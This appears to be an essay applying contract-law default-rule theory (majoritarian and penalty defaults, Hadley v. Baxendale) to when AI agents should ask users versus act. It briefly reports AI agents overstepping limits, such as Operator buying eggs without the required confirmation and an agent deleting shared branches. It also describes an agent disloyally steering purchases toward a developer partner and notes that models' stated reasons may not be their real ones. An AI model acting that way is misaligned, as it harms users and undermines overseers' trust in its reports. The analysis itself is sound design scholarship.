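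The best estimate of a legislature's preferences can be a reading other than the most likely one. Elhauge imagines a statute with a right-wing reading that has a 40% chance of matching the legislature's preferences, a left-wing reading with 35% and a moderate one with 25%. If a court causes one unit of dissatisfaction when it misses by one step and two when it picks the opposite extreme, the expected dissatisfaction is 0.95 for the right-wing reading (0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1), 1.05 for the left-wing reading and 0.75 for the moderate one. The moderate reading is the least likely to be correct, but it never misses by more than one step. With these probabilities, it remains the best choice as long as picking the opposite extreme is at least about 1.43 times as bad as missing by one step.

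Elhauge thinks courts should sometimes choose a reading that the legislature probably doesn't want, so that the legislature responds by making its wishes clear. This resembles the penalty default in contract law. His main example is *Hamdan*, in which the Supreme Court interpreted statutes in favour of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay who wanted their cases heard. The prisoners had almost no political influence, so Congress would have been unlikely to correct a mistake against them. A ruling in their favour was almost certain to provoke a response, and Congress did pass a law that settled the matter.

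The technique works only if the legislature is significantly more likely to correct one mistake than the other. Suppose a court thinks reading A has a 60% chance of matching what Congress wants and reading B has a 40% chance. Suppose also that Congress would correct a mistaken choice of A 10% of the time. Choosing A then leaves the wrong rule in force 36% of the time (0.40 × 0.90). Choosing B does better only if Congress would correct a mistaken choice of B more than 40% of the time. If the court were 80% confident in A, Congress would have to correct a mistaken choice of B more than 77.5% of the time.

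The obvious objection is that legislatures seldom respond. They are busy, and a committee or the president may block a majority that wants to overturn a ruling. If Congress corrected a mistaken B only 15% of the time, choosing B in the 60–40 case would leave the wrong rule in force 51% of the time. Elhauge largely anticipates this objection by restricting the technique to disputes in which one side can get the legislature's attention. But somebody has to judge which disputes those are, and Garrett (2009), in *Preferences, Laws, and Default Rules*, doubts that courts can manage the calculation.

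Garrett also doubts Elhauge's claim that courts follow his scheme. Elhauge relied heavily on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to government agencies' readings of unclear laws, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. That weakens his description of American practice more than his argument about what judges should do. Garrett also criticizes Elhauge for giving little guidance on how courts should decide whether a statute is unclear, which they must do before his defaults take effect. AI agents have the same difficulty deciding whether an instruction is unclear.

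An assistant can prompt a user much more easily than a court can prompt Congress, so eliciting is more attractive for assistants. However, Congress can replace a bad interpretation with a new statute, while a user may be unable to restore a deleted branch. An assistant that wants to provoke a correction therefore has to choose something harmless, such as leaving the branches alone and telling the user.

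### Where agency law does not fit software

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Kleinberger (2011), who wrote a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program cannot be one, even when it acts as an intermediary. Desai and Riedl explain that the doctrine doesn't transfer directly because agency begins with both parties' consent, which software can't give. Agency law also disciplines agents through the threat of lawsuits and lost pay, which a program has no reason to fear.

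Desai and Riedl see a danger in regarding software as an independent agent. Air Canada once argued that its customer-service chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, after the chatbot had promised a customer a price that the airline didn't want to honour. The airline lost. Desai and Riedl expect more companies to try this argument if people get used to seeing software this way, and they want responsibility to stay with the companies behind it.

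They propose using agency law as a list of harms that engineers can prevent by other means. In some respects software is easier to control than a person. A human agent can fail to tell her principal something important, whereas developers can build a program that reports it every time. A program that buys things online also depends on the seller's system accepting the order, and the seller can demand proof of identity and payment first.

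Desai and Riedl find that the largest gap is in loyalty. In their example, a user asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent chooses a shop that charges $350 because that shop has an arrangement with the agent's developer, even though another shop sells the identical model for $300. The agent has followed the instruction exactly, so a spending limit or a price-based approval rule wouldn't catch the problem. A human agent who did this without the principal's informed consent would have breached her duty of loyalty.

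It is also unclear whom the software is supposed to be loyal to. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the instructions of the business that deploys a model above the user's. One of its examples is a shop's AI assistant that steers a customer away from a question about a competitor's products. Desai and Riedl conclude that if such an assistant were legally an agent, it would be the shop's agent, not the customer's. Applying the rule about reading an instruction as the principal would mean it requires knowing who the principal is, and many products have at least two candidates.

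Desai and Riedl mostly leave open the question of when an assistant should stop and ask. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, was supposed to ask before any significant or irreversible step, yet a *Washington Post* reporter found that it had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 without consulting him. Asking about everything would have prevented this, but users would soon tire of it. Desai and Riedl call for research into when an agent should clarify the task at the start and when it should seek confirmation just before acting.

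They also suggest that an agent explain itself before it does anything it can't reverse. In the courier example, it would tell the user that it was about to spend $150 on FedEx because she had stressed the urgency and set no price limit, and she could then set one. The law doesn't require this of the human assistant, who already has the authority to choose, but a program can do it easily. Desai and Riedl warn that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and that a plausible explanation can make people trust a system more than they should, but the user can at least check the courier and the price herself.

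## What if the default is what most users would choose?

A majoritarian default gives everyone the setting that most people would choose. The majority gets what it wants without doing anything, and only the minority has to change the setting. Contract scholars usually start from this kind of default. It is simpler than the approach in agency law, which sets a human agent's discretion by the kind of work she does.

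Goetz and Scott, in *The Mitigation Principle* (1983), asked what arrangement most bargainers would prefer. In *Corporate Control Transactions* (1982), Easterbrook and Fischel had similarly derived managers' duties to investors from the contract the two sides would have made if bargaining cost nothing. Judge Richard Posner applied much the same test in a 1991 contract case. Burton (2016), in *Collapsing Illusions*, points out that the majority-preference test differs from the costless-bargaining test. Researchers can in principle count what a majority wants, but they cannot observe what people would agree to if bargaining cost nothing.

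In *Contract Law*, Craswell (1998) gives two economic reasons for defaults that match what most people would choose. Some events are so unlikely that nobody would spend time writing a term about them. The default will then apply whatever it is, so people get a good rule only if lawmakers choose one. In other cases, people could write their own term, and a default that matches their wishes saves them the cost of doing so.

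Both reasons apply to assistants, and a good default mostly helps people who wouldn't have changed a bad one. If the user with the old branches didn't know that the agent could reach her team's server, she would never have looked for a setting that controlled this, so the default would have decided it. A user who is only tired of approval prompts can probably find the setting in a minute or two, so a default that suited her would have saved her very little effort.

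Craswell also considers people who would choose a rule that is worse for them because they misjudge the risks. If the default is easy to change, the law might as well give them the rule they would choose, since they will switch to it anyway. If it is hard to change, most people will keep whatever they get, and there is a case for choosing the rule that is better for them. Someone who has never lost work to an agent may well misjudge the risk.

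### When the minority's rule costs less

Ayres and Gertner argued in their 1989 article on filling gaps in contracts that majority preference isn't enough to justify a default. A default burdens people who change it and people who would benefit from changing it but don't. Either burden can be much larger for one group than for another, so the default with the smallest total burden may be one that only a minority prefers. Their *Majoritarian vs. Minoritarian Defaults* (1999) identifies other reasons a lawmaker concerned with efficiency might reject the majority's rule.

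Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of an assistant's users want it to act on its own initiative, and each loses 2 units if it keeps asking first. The other 30% want it to ask, and each loses 20 units if it doesn't. A user who changes the setting loses 1 unit. These are average losses over a user's whole time with the assistant, so they don't determine whether it should ask before any particular action.

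If all users switch whenever switching leaves them better off, nobody suffers the larger losses. Under an ask-first default, the 70% who prefer initiative each lose 1 unit by switching, which averages 0.7 units across all users. Under an initiative default, only the 30% who prefer to be asked switch, so the average loss is 0.3 units. The majority's choice therefore leads to less than half the loss, as the majoritarian argument predicts.

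Now suppose that a share *f* of each group never changes any setting. Under ask-first, each person in the majority loses 1 unit if she switches and 2 if she doesn't, so the average loss per user is 0.7(1 + *f*). Under initiative, each person in the minority loses 1 unit if she switches and 20 if she doesn't, so the average is 0.3(1 + 19*f*). The two averages are equal when *f* is 8%, and ask-first has the lower average loss when *f* is higher.

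| Share who never switch | Cost per user, ask-first | Cost per user, initiative |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 8% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 25% | 0.88 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 3.15 |
| 100% | 1.40 | 6.00 |

Eight per cent is a low threshold, since studies often find that far more people than that keep the default. But the example assumes that both groups are equally slow to switch, and someone who stands to lose 20 units has more reason to find the setting than someone who stands to lose 2. In the worst case for ask-first, nobody in the majority switches. Even then, ask-first leads to a smaller total loss if more than about 19% of the cautious users fail to switch.

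Cautious users may also be slower to notice that they have the wrong setting. An impatient user under ask-first is reminded that she might prefer another mode every time the assistant asks a question, while a cautious user under initiative may notice nothing wrong until the assistant deletes something she wanted to keep.

The result depends heavily on setting the cautious users' loss at 20 units. If their loss were below about 4.7, a default of initiative would produce the smaller overall loss even if nobody ever switched. Automated review could bring it close to that level. If a reviewing model stopped three-quarters of the damage to these users, their loss would fall to 5, and initiative would be the better default as long as fewer than 80% of users never switched (ignoring the cost of the review). Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default is easiest to defend on the ground that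 automated review reduces this loss, though that argument covers only damage the reviewer can detect.

### What do most users want?

The majoritarian approach also requires most people to want the same term, and Burton doubts that they usually do. He argues that the value of a contract term often depends on the terms around it. In his example, a buyer orders a new sailboat "of the first quality". The contract also requires her to accept the boat whatever its defects, report any problem within seven days, give up the right to cancel, and bring any lawsuit within thirty days of delivery. The promise of quality is then worth very little, and it would make no sense to ask how much buyers in general value it.

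Settings for agents depend on each other in the same way. Whether someone wants an assistant to ask before deleting files depends on whether she can get them back, what else the assistant can access and whether she'll be told about the deletion afterwards. Researchers who ask people whether they'd like an assistant to "check with you first" won't learn much unless they also describe the rest of the product.

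Burton also asks who the "voters" are. For an agent, they could be users, sessions or individual actions, and the majority choice might depend on which are counted if a few people account for most of the use. The majority can also change as agents improve or users gain experience.

The few surveys of programmers suggest that many want something between constant questions and none. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents, nearly all of them with at least eight years' experience. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints during the task over a single confirmation at the end. Neither sample is large, and 21 experienced engineers may differ a great deal from people who use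 Claude or ChatGPT for office work. Still, a developer who offered only "always ask" and "never ask" would probably leave out the most popular choice.

### Tailored and personalised defaults

If users differ this much, they needn't all have the same default. Ayres and Gertner distinguish untailored defaults, which supply one standard term to everybody, from tailored defaults, which supply what the particular parties would have agreed to. American sales law uses both. Its rule on the place of delivery is untailored because it is the same for every contract. Its rule on price is tailored. If a contract doesn't state a price, the buyer owes a "reasonable" one, and a court has to work out what that is for those goods at that time.

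Tailoring defaults to each situation also has drawbacks. Craswell explains that lawmakers can rarely write a separate rule for every situation, so they use vague standards instead. Courts then make mistakes applying those standards, lawsuits cost more, and people can't easily predict what rule will govern them.

An assistant that is supposed to ask when a request is "genuinely ambiguous" has a tailored default, and one that asks before every shell command has an untailored one. The tailored assistant should interrupt less often and at better moments, but its user can't be sure that it will ask before deleting a branch. The user of the untailored assistant knows that it will.

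In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014), the law professors Porat and Strahilevitz proposed giving different people different default terms, based on data about their characteristics and past behaviour. A developer could likewise start new programmers on ask-first and experienced ones on initiative, or base each person's default on how they used an earlier version. Each user would still have a fixed setting that she could look up, so a personalised default can be more predictable than one the assistant works out anew for each request.

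Personalisation requires information that some users would rather not provide. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which personalisation made less difference to people's privacy concerns, trust and willingness to use an agent when the agent's autonomy depended on the risk of each step. Varying autonomy with risk may therefore make personalisation easier to accept, and a developer can do this without knowing anything about the user.

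### How accurately can a system learn what a user wants?

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts whether a user would let an assistant share a piece of personal data. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 permission questions, such as whether the assistant could give certain details to a travel-booking tool. For each question, they could choose to always share the data, share it this time but be asked again, refuse this time but be asked again, or never share it.

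The system gave a language model the user's earlier decisions, age group, education and attitudes to privacy, and also used the choices of people who had answered similarly. With the full set of earlier answers, it was right 85.1% of the time. It wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests that users would have refused, and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they would have allowed.

When Wu and colleagues counted only the predictions in which the system was most confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%. But these predictions covered 25.9% of the requests, so the user would have to decide the rest herself or accept less reliable guesses.

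For users with no earlier answers, accuracy was only 66.9%. A system that ignored the user and always chose "allow" would have done slightly better, because 69% of the decisions in the data were "allow". Such a system would be a pure majoritarian default. It is a poor standard despite its accuracy, because it would have shared data in all 2,319 cases where someone had said never to. When the user had answered between one and four earlier queries, accuracy rose to 77.7%.

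We can apply these error rates to the 70/30 example, although they come from a different kind of decision. Suppose a system assigns each user either initiative or ask-first, and nobody changes the setting. With Wu and colleagues' error rates for users with a full history, the average loss would be 1.12 units, compared with 1.4 if everyone got ask-first. With their error rates for users without a history, it would be 2.32. On these numbers, a developer should give new users ask-first and start personalising only after the system has seen a fair number of their decisions.

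Accuracy also varied widely between users. It was 69.7% for the fifth of users whose choices were hardest to predict and 97.6% for the easiest fifth. People who gave similar answers across all areas of life were easier to predict than people who, for instance, shared freely with fitness apps but not with banks. By type of data, accuracy ranged from 100% for hobbies to 59.1% for payment details. Most mistakes on payment details were refusals of requests that users would have allowed, which is usually the less harmful kind of mistake.

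Wu and colleagues trained and tested the system only on the "always" and "never" answers. In about 56% of answers, on average, the person instead wanted the assistant to ask again next time. The system can therefore predict what people would decide once they are ready to stop being asked, but it wasn't tested on whether they are ready, which may matter more for an autonomy setting.

Shukla and colleagues built a programming agent, also called Hedwig, that tries to learn this. It scores each action it proposes, based on factors such as the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Hedwig carries out high-scoring actions silently. It also carries out those with middling scores, but lists them for the developer to review afterwards. It stops to ask only when the score is low. Every decision the developer makes adjusts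 the scoring, and she can also set firm rules that the learning never overrides.

Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks that involved 11 changes to files. They invented a cautious developer and a permissive one. Hedwig learned each one's preferences from 20 made-up decisions, while Claude Code received them as written instructions. A separate language model judged that the cautious developer would want to review four of the changes and the permissive one none. (The comparison left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, which don't depend on what the developer has written.)

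For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four changes and two others. Claude Code asked about only two of the four, and missed two changes it had specific instructions to raise. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.

This was a single run with no real users, and Shukla and colleagues present it as an illustration. If the pattern holds, it favours Hedwig wherever a missed question does much more harm than an unnecessary one, as in the 70/30 example. But Hedwig doesn't yet take into account whether a change can be reversed, which would matter a lot in the branch case. Also, if a developer approves things without reading them, any system of this kind will learn that she doesn't want to be asked, when she may only have been in a hurry.

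### Asking everyone to choose

A developer could also set no default and make each user pick a mode before starting. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this active choosing. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), he argues that the case for it is strongest when people differ widely and when whoever would set the default knows little about them or has interests of their own. He thinks a default is better when the question is unfamiliar or technical, because many people would rather not answer it.

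Both sides of his argument apply to agents. Users differ, and developers have a financial interest in the default, so there is good reason not to let developers choose it for everyone. But a person who has just installed an agent has little idea how often it will interrupt her or what it might break.

In the 70/30 example, suppose choosing a mode at the start takes everyone 1 unit of effort, the same as changing a setting later. If everyone chooses correctly, the total burden is 1 unit per user. That is lower than under an ask-first default once more than 43% of people never switch, and lower than under an initiative default once more than 12% never switch. A clear question during setup might well take less effort than finding a setting in a menu. If it took half a unit, active choosing would be better than an ask-first default no matter how many people never switch.

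But if one person in ten picked the wrong mode and kept it, the average loss would rise by 0.74 units, mostly because of cautious users who had chosen initiative. Active choosing, at 1 unit per choice, would then be worse than an ask-first default that nobody ever changed. So choosing works only if people understand the question, and new users often won't.

Shukla and colleagues observe that developers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for a while. This suggests starting with ask-first and letting users choose a level of autonomy after a week or so, when they know what the interruptions are like. The agent could also show each user which actions it had asked about and how she had answered. But after a week of being asked about everything, users would still know very little about the damage the agent might do without asking, so the question put to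 them would need to describe that damage as well.

### Can anyone know enough to set a good default?

Schwartz and Scott (2016), in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, doubt that drafters of general rules can ever work out which default is best. They have in mind the lawyers and professors who write model laws and restatements for American business. (The Scott is the same one who, with Goetz, had earlier asked what most bargainers would prefer.)

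They consider a clause on when electronics manufacturers and retailers can end their contracts. Two-thirds of the manufacturer-retailer pairs prefer rule A, which is worth 100 to each of them, and the rest prefer rule B. If B is worth 220 to each pair in the minority, and neither group gains anything from the other rule, B is the better default, because the majority is only twice as large and 220 is more than twice 100. If the minority pairs would also get 50 from A, they each lose only 170 under A, and A is better. If B is worth 175 to them and A would leave them 50 worse off, they each lose 225 under A, and B is better.

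The drafters would need to know all these amounts, then repeat the exercise for clothing, machinery and every other trade, and again whenever conditions changed. Schwartz and Scott think this is hopeless for people who write rules "over conference tables". They think general default rules seldom suit parties as varied as American businesses.

Their treatment of opting out makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. When they suppose that the minority can opt out of rule A for 30, they add the 30 to the 175 that rule B is worth, and conclude that B should still be the default. But a pair that opts out of A still gets the 175 from B and loses only the 30, so A is the better default. The large losses fall on people who keep a rule that doesn't suit them, as in the 70/30 example. If businesses with good lawyers opt out reliably, drafters can be wrong fairly often without causing large losses.

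Businesses reject defaults they dislike. Courts once made manufacturers liable for the damage caused by defective goods unless the contract said otherwise. From the 1930s, manufacturers routinely excluded this liability in their contracts, until there were none left for the default to govern. The defaults that have lasted suit almost any trade. If a seller fails to deliver, for instance, the buyer can recover the difference between the contract price and the market price, and a court needs to know only those two prices.

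Schwartz and Scott take the survival of such rules as evidence that businesses accept them. A developer can't draw the same conclusion when users leave a setting alone, because many may not know it exists.

In other respects a developer is better placed than the drafters. Schwartz and Scott limit their argument to commercial contracts and leave out defaults that a firm sets for its own employees or customers. They also acknowledge that a rule's effects are easier to predict when it covers a smaller field, and a default for one programming agent covers a much smaller field than a rule for the American economy. The developer can see which actions users approve, which ones they undo and how many people change the setting. It can also try different defaults on different groups. But it mostly can't tell from its records how much a user lost when the agent got something wrong, and the 70/30 example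 depends on that number more than on any other.

Some defaults for assistants resemble the rules that Schwartz and Scott expect to last. For example, Claude Code's block on deleting things that the user didn't name and Claude didn't create would make as much sense for emails and shared documents as for code. A default for how often to check in during a long task is much less likely to suit everyone.

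Schwartz and Scott are also sceptical of defaults that merely require people to act reasonably. Anyone can easily write "behave reasonably" into a contract, so a law that supplies the phrase saves nobody any work and leaves a court to decide what it means. Businesses that use such phrases usually pair them with specific duties. A franchise agreement might list dozens of requirements and then demand "best efforts", and a court can use the list to work out what the efforts were supposed to achieve. Similarly, an assistant told only to use good judgement has little guidance. Specific instructions, such as to leave the main branch alone and never to email clients, would also give it some idea of what the user would mind.

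### A default as a fair starting point

Stone's *Democratic Defaults* (2026) accepts much of this criticism but defends majoritarian defaults for a different reason. She sees a contract as two people's joint attempt to settle what they owe each other. Because they may come to understand this better over time, the agreement is provisional, and they ought to revise it together. She therefore thinks a court that fills a gap should give them a fair and neutral baseline for working out the answer themselves.

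Stone thinks the term that typical parties would choose is a good baseline. It shows the parties what is normal, gives a reasonable result if they can't agree, and leaves open anything peculiar to their relationship. Since it needn't produce the greatest possible benefit, the court doesn't have to find out how much every kind of party would gain or lose. Stone therefore concludes that Schwartz and Scott's pessimism is unwarranted.

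Her example is a sale in which the parties haven't fixed a price. The law supplies a reasonable price at the time of delivery, and in a competitive market a court can use the market price. She is more cautious where one side has market power, because the "typical" price will then reflect that side's interests. When the missing term is too personal to have a typical version, she thinks the court should often decline to fill the gap. In a 1916 New York case, an employer promised an architect a "fair share" of the profits. Nobody could say what share the two had in mind, so the court refused to enforce the promise.

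Like Stone's theory, *Autonomy Defaults in Contract Law* judges defaults by something other than efficiency. It argues that a default is justified to the extent that it helps people to "write and rewrite" the story of their own lives.

An assistant can follow Stone's approach by offering the typical interpretation as a proposal. It could tell the user that people who ask for a branch clean-up usually mean the finished branches on their own machine, list those branches, and let her change the list before it deletes anything. The default then informs her decision, as Stone intends. If the assistant deleted them straight away, she would have no chance to discuss the choice first.

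Her caution about market power also applies to developers. If most users keep a mode because the developer chose and promoted it, the "typical" choice partly reflects the developer's interests, which makes it a less neutral baseline than a competitive market price.

Stone also limits the parties' authority to matters that don't affect other people's rights. In her view, two people may settle what they owe each other because nobody else has a stake in it. But the branches on the server belong to a whole team. Even if most users would let an agent delete them without asking, their colleagues haven't agreed to it, and a majority of users can't agree for them.

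## When should the default be one that users will want to change?

A majoritarian default spares most people from having to state their wishes. That is a drawback when one person knows something that should change how another acts, because a default that suits her gives her no reason to mention it. In their 1989 article on filling gaps in contracts, Ayres and Gertner suggested that lawmakers sometimes use a penalty default, a rule that at least one party doesn't want, to give that party a reason to state its wishes. The only penalty for staying silent is getting the unwanted rule. Lawyers also call such a default information-forcing, because a person can escape it only by revealing what she knows or wants.

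Ayres and Gertner's two main examples are a rule of American sales law and an English case from 1854. The sales rule makes sense even if nobody wants to withhold information, but their account of the English case depends on someone wanting to do so.

### A sale with no quantity

If a grocer agrees to buy apples and the contract omits the price, American sales law supplies a reasonable one. But if the contract omits the quantity, courts generally won't enforce it, which in effect sets the quantity at zero. Ayres and Gertner called this a penalty default because people who make a contract to trade apples presumably don't want that result.

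The law treats the two gaps differently because a court can look up the market price of apples on the delivery date, but there is no market quantity. To work out how many boxes the grocer wanted, the court would have to hear evidence about her shop, her storage and her earlier orders, and it might still get the number wrong. She could have written "200 boxes" in a few seconds. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) recounts Ayres and Gertner's argument that when courts would find it costly to discover what the parties wanted, a default that pushes the parties to write it down may be more efficient. Ayres and Gertner added that the public subsidises the courts. Parties who leave a gap therefore save a little effort partly at the public's expense.

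The grocer and the seller may both know that they mean 200 boxes, but the rule still gives them a reason to write the number down. Writing it beforehand takes less work than reconstructing it later.

A contract can also be enforceable without stating a quantity. If a factory owner promises to buy all the coal her factory needs, a court will enforce the promise because it can measure her good-faith needs. An instruction to an assistant can be definite in the same way. "Delete my local copies of the branches I merged last month" doesn't name any branches, but the assistant has little to guess about which ones to delete.

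The same reasoning applies to the user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". She could have added "only on my laptop" in a second or two, whereas restoring shared branches might take her team a morning. Her colleagues would do some of that work, much as the public pays part of the cost of a vague contract, so she may word the request less carefully than she would if only her own work were at risk. This is a reason to push her to be specific, even though she isn't hiding anything.

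### The miller and the carrier

In *Hadley v. Baxendale*, the crankshaft of a mill's steam engine broke, and the millers sent it by carrier to engineers who would use it as a pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it late, and the millers sued for the profits they lost while the mill stood idle. The court held that they could recover only losses that follow from such a delay in the ordinary course of things, or that both sides could reasonably have foreseen when they made the contract. A carrier who doesn't know that a mill has stopped can't foresee its lost profits, since the mill might have a spare shaft. If the millers had explained their situation when they made the contract, they would have had a much better claim.

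Suppose that carriers instead had to pay for whatever a customer lost. A miller without a spare shaft would have no reason to mention it, because he would be fully compensated anyway and the carrier might charge him more if he spoke up. Kostritsky (1998), in *"Why Infer"?*, summarises Ayres and Gertner's worry that the high-loss miller conceals his situation to get a price that other customers subsidise, and that the carrier fails to take precautions that would have been worth their cost. Economists call this pooling, where customers with very different stakes behave alike and the carrier has to treat them alike.

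Under the rule in *Hadley*, a miller who says nothing risks losing his profits. If those profits are large enough, he speaks up, pays more and gets a faster delivery or a promise of full compensation. The carrier can also infer that customers who say nothing probably have little at stake. Economists call this separating, because the carrier can tell the two groups apart by how they behave.

The default also determines which group has to ask for different terms. Craswell explains that if the law provides little compensation, buyers with a lot at stake have a reason to ask for more. If it provides a lot, buyers with little at stake may offer to accept less for a lower price. Either default can reveal which buyers have a lot at stake, but one may require far more people to ask for a change than the other.

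Getting people to reveal how they differ is not always useful. Craswell notes that a mass business may be unable to adjust its service or prices for one buyer, and then learning about that buyer's losses doesn't help it. An assistant can adjust more easily, for example by copying one user's files before moving them and skipping this step for the next user.

### An example with 100 users

Some invented numbers illustrate how the two defaults compare. Suppose an assistant reorganises files for 100 users. Without special care, the expected loss is 1 unit for each of the 90 users with ordinary files and 100 units for each of the 10 with irreplaceable files. Special care prevents the loss but imposes a burden of 5 units per user. A user who tells the assistant which kind of handling she wants bears a burden of 0.5 units.

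If the assistant somehow knew which files were irreplaceable, it would take care only with those. The ten careful jobs would cost 50 and the ordinary users would lose 90, for a total of 140.

If ordinary handling is the default, the ten users with irreplaceable files speak up, and each bears a burden of 5.5, or 55 in all. Adding the ordinary users' losses of 90 gives a total of 145. If careful handling is the default, the ninety ordinary users speak up, because each bears a burden of 1.5 by asking for ordinary handling, compared with 5 by accepting careful handling. Their burdens add up to 135, and careful handling for the other ten adds 50, for a total of 185.

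| Default | Total cost if everyone speaks when it pays | Total cost if nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary handling | 145 | 1,090 |
| Careful handling | 185 | 500 |

Ordinary handling is the equivalent of the rule in *Hadley*. It is less burdensome when users speak up, because only the ten with irreplaceable files have to. When nobody speaks up, the assistant treats all 100 users alike, and under ordinary handling those ten lose a total of 1,000. If the same share of each group fails to speak up, careful handling becomes the less burdensome default once that share passes about 6%.

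Craswell warns that people may forget to change a penalty default and end up with a rule that lawmakers never meant to suit them. How serious this is depends on the rule. As in the 70/30 example, forgetting does less harm under the default that most people dislike. Most of these 100 users would want to change the careful-handling default, but an ordinary user who forgets to change it wastes only 3.5 units, while a user with irreplaceable files who forgets to change ordinary handling loses an extra 94.5.

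The example assumes that users know which group they belong to. Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, objected that losses are uncertain, so a party may stay silent even under a penalty default. Under ordinary handling, a user who isn't sure whether her files are irreplaceable gains by speaking only if she puts the chance above about 4.5%. A user who wrongly believes she has copies of everything will put it lower and say nothing. Ayres and Gertner, among others, replied that such silence isn't inevitable and need not be common. In *Hadley reprise*, Adler agreed "emphatically" that a penalty default can sometimes separate people efficiently.

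Kostritsky makes a different objection, which matters more for assistants. Ayres and Gertner show how a legal rule can induce the miller to speak, but they don't consider whether the carrier could find out more cheaply by screening his customers. His clerk could ask each customer whether anything depended on next-day delivery. In the example, if the assistant asked all 100 users and each answer added 0.5, the total would be 190. That is slightly worse than either default when everyone speaks unprompted, but better than both once more than about 5% of each group would otherwise stay silent. If the assistant could narrow the search to 20 users, including all ten with irreplaceable files, and ask only them, the total would be 150.

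A default between the two extremes may also do better than either. *Quantifying Foreseeability* (Bar-Gill, 2006) models buyers whose losses vary continuously and calculates the limit the law should set on compensation when a contract doesn't specify one. If communication costs are low, the best limit is well above the average buyer's loss, so only buyers with unusually large losses need to ask for more. By analogy, an assistant could by default take enough care to protect files somewhat more valuable than the average user's, and leave people with exceptional needs to ask for more. If an automatic backup brought the cost of care below 1 unit, care would be worth taking even for ordinary files, and nobody would need to ask for it.

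### Does contract law contain any penalty defaults?

Boardman counted about twenty articles that had taken penalty defaults as a central topic by 2006. In *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006), the law professor Eric Posner called the penalty default "a theoretical curiosity that has no existence in contract doctrine".

Both of Ayres and Gertner's examples have another explanation. Most of a carrier's customers probably have ordinary losses, so the rule in *Hadley* may be what most of them would choose. In the example with 100 users, the equivalent rule suited ninety. The rule on missing quantities may reflect doubt about whether the parties had agreed at all. According to Schwartz and Scott, courts traditionally presumed that people didn't yet mean to be bound if they hadn't settled an important term and had left no objective way to fill it in. A grocer and a farmer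 who haven't decided how many apples to trade may well still be negotiating.

Schwartz and Scott also describe judges as trying to recover and enforce what the parties intended, which makes them reluctant to fill a gap with a term that contradicts those intentions. Such a judge is unlikely to deliberately choose a term the parties would dislike.

Ayres (2006), in *Ya-Huh*, answered that penalty defaults exist and should exist. The claim that they should exist was a reply to the economist Eric Maskin, who set aside what the law contains and asked, in *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, whether economic theory gives any reason to want such rules. Ayres read him as claiming that they are not efficient.

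Ayres had already disputed a broader criticism from Posner in 2003. Posner had judged economic scholarship on contracts partly by whether it could explain existing law, which Ayres called a straw man because modern scholars mostly weren't trying to predict the current rules. If Ayres is right, finding few penalty defaults in reported cases doesn't show that lawmakers would be wrong to adopt one.

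Boardman thinks that contract law contains at least one penalty default, the rule that courts read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. Courts apply this rule mostly to insurance policies, where it means the customer is covered. Posner had concluded that it was not a penalty default. Boardman replies that insurers can escape the rule by writing a clearer clause, and that many courts apply it to punish unclear drafting and get the clause rewritten.

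If she is right, Posner's claim is too strong, but her account of the rule is discouraging. She finds that the rule doesn't consistently lead insurers to inform customers better, and that in a significant minority of cases it widens the misunderstanding between them. Customers are hard to inform, and insurers can tolerate the penalty as long as it falls equally on their competitors and customers ultimately pay for it through their premiums.

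Courts also sometimes find gaps that aren't there. In one Texas case, a policy excluded damage from "water below the surface of the ground", and the water had come from an underground main. The court held that the exclusion might mean only natural water, because an insurer that meant all water "would have said so". Boardman objects that the clause didn't mention the water's temperature or colour either, and that a promise of "delivery on Tuesday" needn't add that Wednesday is excluded. An assistant would make the same mistake if it treated every unstated detail as a gap, for example by requiring someone who asks it to delete a file to specify the time of day.

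### What should happen when an assistant meets a gap?

None of these scholars was writing about AI agents, so the lessons for assistants are inferences. The closest equivalent of the missing-quantity rule is an assistant that stops when it finds an important gap in its instructions. Refusing to enforce a contract and stopping a task are both penalties that mostly leave people where they were before. The grocer keeps her money and the farmer keeps his apples when a court won't enforce their sale, and the user still has all her branches when an agent stops before deleting anything.

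A harsher penalty would be to carry out the user's words exactly, whatever the result. An assistant told to clean up a desktop would then delete every file on it. This would teach the user to write more precise instructions, but only by making her lose something she might not be able to recover. If the instruction concerned a shared server, her colleagues would suffer the loss too.

The penalty also doesn't need to be very large. In the example, the burden of speaking up is 0.5, so any penalty above that gives a user who knows the rule a reason to speak. A larger penalty might reach a few people who underestimate it, but it hurts everyone who stays silent because they forgot the rule or never knew it. A pause of a few minutes is a much better penalty than a deleted folder, provided it is annoying enough to make people answer.

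Stopping can still do harm, however. A user who leaves an agent running overnight may find in the morning that it stopped a minute after she left, and a grocer who was counting on the apples may have turned down another supplier. Usually the user loses only time, but the delay can cause further damage when the agent is supposed to stop an attack on a server or renew a certificate before midnight. In those cases stopping doesn't leave the user where she started, so the comparison with an unenforced sale fails.

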